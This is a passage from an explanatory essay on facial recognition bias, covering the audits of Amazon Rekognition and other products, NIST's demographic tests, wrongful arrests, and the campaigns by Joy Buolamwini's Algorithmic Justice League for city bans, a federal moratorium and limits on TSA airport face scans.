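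Finally, Amazon complained that it could not reproduce the results. The signatories replied that the benchmark was available under licence. IBM and Microsoft had been unable to license it but got comparable results by following the paper's instructions, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

### What a confidence threshold changes

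Amazon and ITIF objected that the audit ignored confidence scores. Rekognition gives each label a score, and Amazon advised customers to discard anything below 99% if a mistake could harm someone. Raji and Buolamwini instead counted whichever label had the higher score, however low it was.

The choice of confidence threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. In its own version of the audit, IBM counted only labels that scored above 99% and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

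Suppose a product labels 271 women and gets 46 wrong, an error rate of 17%. If only 200 of those labels pass the threshold and seven of them are wrong (the 200 and the seven are invented for illustration), the error rate drops to 3.5%. The product is no better; it just gives no answer for the other 71 women, 39 of whom it would have mislabelled.

ITIF cited IBM's figures as evidence that the audit exaggerated the problem. It mistakenly attributed the 16.97% to the first audit, in which IBM's rate was 34.7%. A threshold is reasonable when customers discard uncertain answers, but a fair comparison would then report each group's error rate and the share of its members who got no answer.

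Some customers ignored Amazon's advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition to search about 350,000 mugshots, said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold" (Biometric Update, *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*). Chris Adzima, an analyst at the office, told O'Brien that any bias in the software did not affect its actions because a person made the final decision.

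In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared members of Congress with mugshots at Rekognition's default confidence threshold of 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, a disproportionate number of whom were people of colour. According to a 2026 Federation of American Scientists report, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Amazon replied that police should use a 99% threshold and that the mix of faces among the mugshots might have skewed the result.

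### Errors in facial recognition itself

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much larger test of facial recognition in December 2019. NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. In verification, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asian countries had no such gap between Asian and white faces. In identification, which NIST tested on 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had the highest rates of false matches, although some of the most accurate algorithms did not have this disparity.

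These results supported Buolamwini's concern about facial recognition, but they do not show that her gender classification figures apply to it. NIST measured a different kind of error and found the highest false match rates in verification among American Indians, a group missing from her benchmark. The study also left the argument about Rekognition unsettled, since Amazon did not take part. Its cloud software did not work with NIST's procedures, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*. NIST credited the two audits with providing a "cautionary tale" but suggested that the way they measured performance had confused the public.

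Facial recognition has since become far more accurate. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the NIST scientist who led the 2019 study, described adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people. Leading algorithms found it from later photographs of him, even one in full profile. He said that a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the right person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and reasonably good. He listed demographics among the caveats, along with twins and partly covered faces.

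If the person is not in the gallery, however, every name the software returns is wrong. A threshold can reduce this risk by letting the software return no match. But investigators often ask for a ranked list of the closest faces, whatever their scores, as the Oregon sheriff's office apparently did.

Large differences between groups remain. The Federation of American Scientists summarised NIST's March 2025 results, which come from comparing good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Across the ten best algorithms, false matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. The top algorithm's false match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. False mismatches varied much less between groups.

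The most extreme ratios are uncertain, because they compare small groups and because wrongly labelled photographs can look like false matches. According to the report, the chief scientist of one face recognition company said that the difference between racial groups is only about a factor of 1.5 in practice. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but NIST's portraits do differ from most police images. Some evidence suggests that the gaps widen as photo quality falls.

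The National Physical Laboratory, a UK government laboratory, tested the software that British police already use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. At a lower setting, the software wrongly returned candidates in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so averaging across gender concealed the group with the most errors, as it did in *Gender Shades*.

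The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it said it was disappointed not to have heard sooner. Police had known for more than a year. They had successfully lobbied to undo a measure against the bias because the measure produced fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

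Human review, which Adzima relied on, does not reliably catch false matches. The software is often better at comparing faces than the people checking it, and it tends to fail on images that are hard for them too. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin, one of those arrested, spent 17 months in jail after police ran a search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police were also at fault because they arrested him without corroborating evidence.

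### The withdrawal from police sales

The open letter had asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, but it continued for more than a year. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted regulation but said in 2019 that a ban on all government use would go too far. In June 2020, protests spread across the United States after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Within a week of each other, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until Congress passed a law on the technology.

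The protests best explain the timing, since the companies had known about the audits for at least 16 months. Microsoft's decision also can't have been mainly about its remaining error gap in gender classification, which had fallen to 1.52 percentage points by August 2018. The audits help to explain why companies under pressure over racism and policing gave up this particular product. Civil rights groups and Amazon shareholders had already cited *Gender Shades* in letters calling for an end to sales to police. Journalists made the same connection in 2020, and a Quartz reporter wrote that the research had inspired IBM's exit, which probably overstates its role in a decision with several causes.

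Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. In June 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw its gender and age estimates, even though its gender classifier had done best in both audits. Both companies still sell facial recognition, and US police can also buy it from other companies. About 10% of US police departments use the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and one of their most common suppliers is Clearview, which says it has collected more than 70 billion face images from the internet.

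## From research to law: the film, the book and the campaigns

Buolamwini's best-known evocative audit is *AI, Ain't I a Woman?* (2018), a short spoken-word film. An evocative audit shows a system's failure through art instead of statistics.

The title comes from a speech attributed to Sojourner Truth, who escaped slavery and addressed a women's rights convention in Ohio in 1851. Buolamwini recites a poem while commercial products from companies including Amazon, IBM and Microsoft analyse portraits of famous Black women such as Truth, Michelle Obama and Serena Williams. Amazon Rekognition labels Oprah Winfrey male, with 76.5% confidence.

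Viewers can spot that mistake without a benchmark because they already know who Winfrey is. Sojourner Truth's portrait adds some history, since she had to argue that Black women counted as women. But Buolamwini chose the pictures, so the film doesn't measure how common such errors are. The Winfrey label also fell below the 99% confidence threshold Amazon recommended, so a customer who followed that advice would not have acted on it.

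### *Coded Bias*

Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* (2020) follows Buolamwini from the white mask to a House hearing in May 2019, but much of it is about other people. In London, plain-clothes police stop a 14-year-old Black schoolboy after live facial recognition misidentifies him. An award-winning Houston teacher gets a poor rating from an algorithm he cannot check. Tenants in Brooklyn fight their landlord's plan to install face scanners at their building's entrance. More accurate software might have spared the schoolboy, but the tenants opposed the scanners even if they worked.

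The film premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020. Online cinema screenings followed that November, then a broadcast on the US public network PBS in March 2021 and a release on Netflix in April. AJL took it on an anniversary tour in 2025 and 2026.

### *Unmasking AI* and the argument about extinction

Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* (2023) is part memoir and part argument, and it focuses on the "excoded", the people AI harms. Someone can be excoded when a hospital lets software decide who gets care or a lender lets an algorithm refuse a loan.

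Buolamwini contrasts the harm AI does to people now with "x-risk", the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction. She considers existing systems more dangerous than hypothetical ones because they are real, and she argues that AI doesn't need superintelligence to kill someone. A false facial recognition match can lead to an armed arrest, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can run them over. She also argues that talk of extinction draws money and lawmakers' attention away from the people being harmed. She doubts the sincerity of companies that say they fear extinction but keep releasing their products. She still supports precautions against lethal AI, including limits on autonomous weapons.

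There is good reason to act on a harm that is already happening, but whether a less certain and much larger harm deserves less effort depends on how likely it is and what anyone can do about it now. Buolamwini's claim about attention is easier to test. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about extinction made people worry more about it, but did not make them worry less about bias or misinformation. This is evidence against Buolamwini's claim as it applies to public opinion. It is weak evidence about research funding or legislators' time, where the competition may be more direct.

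### The objection to accuracy as a remedy

Other critics of surveillance had a different objection to her work. If an audit prompts a vendor to fix software that fails on Black faces, the police get a better tool for watching Black people. The programmer Nabil Hassein made this argument in a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, saying he had no reason to support technology that made it easier for the state to recognise members of his community.

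The 2018 re-test gives the objection some support, because the products named in *Gender Shades* improved most on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini had raised a similar worry in her master's thesis, but her early practical proposals were mostly for better benchmarks and testing.

AJL then began calling for limits on how face software is used. In December 2018 it launched the Safe Face Pledge with Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology. Companies that signed agreed to check their face software for bias and to keep it out of lethal weapons and secret government surveillance. A few small firms signed, but Amazon, IBM and Microsoft did not. In 2020 Buolamwini and three other computer scientists proposed a federal office, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, to regulate face software according to the risk of each use. By 2025 AJL wanted the government to stop scanning faces at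 airport checkpoints.

AJL still asks agencies to publish error rates by group, but treats this as one condition among several. This is sounder than relying on error gaps alone, because a case against facial recognition based on its errors weakens as the technology improves. Asking for consent can protect travellers, who can decline a face scan, but police don't ask a suspect's permission before searching a mugshot database. For policing, AJL therefore has to argue for legal limits instead.

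### Congress and the Massachusetts bans

Buolamwini testified to two House committees in 2019, the Oversight Committee in May and the Science Committee on 26 June. She cited both audits in her written statement for the June hearing. She also discussed systems that do not identify faces, including 24 leading methods for detecting pedestrians, which missed children more often than adults in a test, and HireVue's use of AI to rate job applicants' video interviews. She wanted outside testing of hiring tools, and regulators with the power to punish violations of civil rights law.

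Her influence on city law is harder to establish. Somerville, Massachusetts, passed the first ban on the East Coast in June 2019, and Brookline and Northampton followed. Cambridge, where AJL is based, had required council approval for any city use of facial recognition since 2018. Its mayor introduced a full ban on 30 July 2019, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Cambridge to take up face surveillance ban*, and the council passed it 9–0 on 13 January 2020. The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge City Council bans facial recognition* reported that the measure bars city departments from using the technology or any information obtained from it.

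Opponents of the technology in Cambridge cited studies of racial bias and high error rates, but GBH's *Cambridge votes to ban face surveillance technology* (2020) does not name the studies. *Gender Shades*, by a researcher from the same city, is a likely candidate, though this is a guess. *Coded Bias* can't have contributed, since it premiered later that month. One councillor, Marc McGovern, wanted the city to hold off until someone could prove the technology safe, a weaker demand than a permanent ban.

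Boston's council voted unanimously on 24 June 2020 to ban the city's use of face surveillance. The ordinance made it illegal for the city to "obtain, retain, possess, access, or use any face surveillance system", according to EPIC's *Boston City Council Votes to Ban Facial Recognition* (2020). One reason the city gave was the technology's lower accuracy on African American, Asian American and Pacific Islander faces. Buolamwini's benchmark included no Asian parliament, so at least part of that claim must rest on other evidence, probably NIST's 2019 study. The vote also had more immediate causes. It came during the protests over George Floyd's murder, and the ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020) links it to the newly public wrongful arrest of Robert Williams.

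The state legislature was considering a wider moratorium when Cambridge voted. It settled for a police reform law in December 2020 that requires officers to get a court order for most facial recognition searches, with exceptions for emergencies.

### The tax agency and ID.me

In 2022 AJL campaigned against an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) identity check and quickly got a result. Under the IRS's plan, people who wanted to use their online tax accounts would have to verify their identity through ID.me, a private company that compared a selfie with a photo ID. Buolamwini argued in *The Atlantic* that the IRS should drop facial recognition.

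ID.me's chief executive had assured the public that the company used only one-to-one matching. In late January he acknowledged that it also searched new selfies against many stored faces to catch fraud. On 7 February the IRS said it would move away from facial recognition.

AJL's part in this is well documented, but it was one of many objectors, including other privacy groups and members of Congress from both parties. ID.me's admission probably hurt the company as much as any of them did. Two weeks later, the IRS announced that taxpayers could verify their identity in a live video interview instead of with a selfie. The selfie remained an option, and the IRS continued to use ID.me.

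### The federal moratorium bill

The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act goes much further. Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley introduced it on 25 June 2020, the day after Boston's vote. It would bar federal agencies from using facial recognition indefinitely and withhold some grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar rules, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020). Under later versions, only an act of Congress could lift the ban, unlawfully obtained matches could not be used in court, and people could sue over misuse of their data.

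Buolamwini endorsed the 2021 version, according to *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation to Ban the Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office. For evidence of bias, however, the announcement cites NIST's finding that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. That was sensible for a bill about facial recognition, since *Gender Shades* measured a different task. Neither Buolamwini nor AJL is listed as an endorser of the 2023 version.

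The bill's supporters disagree about what would justify lifting the ban. In 2021 Senator Ron Wyden wanted to put the technology "on ice until there is proof it can be used effectively and safely", an argument that weakens as error rates fall. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use of Facial Recognition* (2023), published by Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, that it considers government face surveillance harmful even at 100% accuracy.

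Lawmakers reintroduced the bill on 25 September 2026, and it has not become law. They were responding partly to a mobile facial recognition app that immigration and border agents use, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). They still cited the figure of 100, which is almost seven years old and was the top of NIST's range. Newer tests also show large gaps, so their argument still holds, but the number describes current software poorly.

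### Face scans at airports

AJL has tested the argument about consent most thoroughly at airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, had face scanners at 16 of them in early 2023. By May 2025 it had more than 2,100 scanners at over 250 airports, and it plans to reach more than 430 airports.

Ordinary checkpoints use verification, which compares the traveller's face with the photograph on their passport or driving licence. TSA PreCheck Touchless ID, a faster lane for people who have enrolled, uses identification, which compares the traveller's face with a gallery of everyone due to travel through the airport that day.

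Accuracy is not AJL's best argument here. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, found its airport systems more than 99% accurate, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). The checkpoint algorithm wrongly rejected 0.21% of West African people, the worst-served group. That was 1.09 times the average, or fewer than two extra rejections in 10,000 checks. False matches varied more, with a rate 5.36 times as high for the worst-served group as for the best-served, but a false match lets an impostor through rather than stopping an honest traveller. Performance at real checkpoints may be worse, and few people have studied it rigorously.

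AJL instead asked whether travellers knew they could refuse. In 2023 it began inviting them to fill in a "TSA scorecard" on its website, with fixed questions and space for comments. In *Comply to Fly?*, Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) analysed 420 of the 864 responses, covering 91 airports. They left out border crossings, airline boarding gates and flights before March 2024, when TSA considered the programme fully operational. The team tagged the comments by hand.

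Of the 420 travellers, 99% said no officer had told them they could opt out. About 56% saw no sign about it, and 74% said they had received no clear information about the programme. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 failed, and the rest were mostly unsure. Another 174 did not ask. Nearly half of them did not know they could, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had a chance, 35 felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences, and eight simply answered "no".

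Some comments described open hostility. A traveller in Seattle said "no thank you" to the camera, and the officer replied that this was ridiculous and that he must be stupid. Of the 192 people who described how officers treated them, 130 reported something negative. Others had no trouble. One traveller in Las Vegas asked to opt out and was told, "That's fine, you just have to tell me."

AJL recruited people through its own website, social media and newsletters, often while telling them about their right to refuse, so these percentages do not describe American travellers in general. The recruitment is surely one reason 58% of those who answered the question had asked to opt out. People with a bad experience also had more reason to respond, which makes the figures on treatment the least reliable. The survey could understate the problem with signs, because AJL's followers knew to look for them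 and other travellers may notice them even less.

The 99% figure is more reliable, since the way AJL found people has little bearing on whether an officer speaks up, although some travellers may have asked to opt out before the officer could say anything. But it doesn't show that officers broke a rule, because TSA's 2020 privacy assessment relied on signs, public information and the obviousness of posing for a camera to inform travellers. The 29 failed requests can't show how often officers refuse, but they are more damaging because TSA's policy is that travellers may always decline.

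TSA says that declining a face scan takes no longer and that travelers who decline keep their place in line. It also says it deletes photographs after a match, except in limited tests. Buolamwini and her colleagues want TSA to halt the scans while the public and Congress decide whether to allow them. If Congress approves the scans, they want them to be opt-in, with officers always offering a manual check.

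The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, had published a staff report on the programme two months earlier, in May 2025. The board's staff recommended keeping the programme voluntary and setting up a way to handle complaints about face scans. TSA had counted only 97 such complaints between May 2023 and February 2024, but its complaint system had no category for them. The staff also found that DHS's chief privacy officer had never done a compliance review that the department's own policy required. AJL cites the staff's findings but goes further by calling for a halt to the programme.

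In September 2026 the DHS inspector general published an audit of the programme. Auditors had covertly tried to get past checkpoints to see whether the technology caught fraudulent IDs and people of interest. AJL had asked for an independent audit of whether the scans work, with public results. This audit met the first part of that request but not the second, because the details of the tests are classified.

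The published half concerned privacy. *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), an article on Bureaucracy Times, a blog critical of federal agencies, reports that TSA's routine deletion worked, but that the company that supplies the scanners could extract images of passports and driving licences during repairs and upgrades without TSA's knowledge. Biometric Update also reported the lack of oversight. Cope and Ladun (2026), in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*, quote the auditors' phrase "significant weakness". The 41 people in AJL's survey who had doubted that TSA would delete their data on time were therefore partly right.

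*Comply to Fly?* did not prompt either review. The board began its project in 2019, and the inspector general started work in February 2025, after 12 senators wrote to him in November 2024. AJL did share early results with the US Commission on Civil Rights in 2024 and met officials from DHS and TSA.

Merkley introduced a bill in 2023 to ban TSA's use of facial recognition outright, but it died without a vote. The milder Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025 would require an alternative to face scans at every checkpoint and limit how long TSA could keep the data. It has sponsors from both parties, but in September 2026 it was still in committee, according to Bureaucracy Times.
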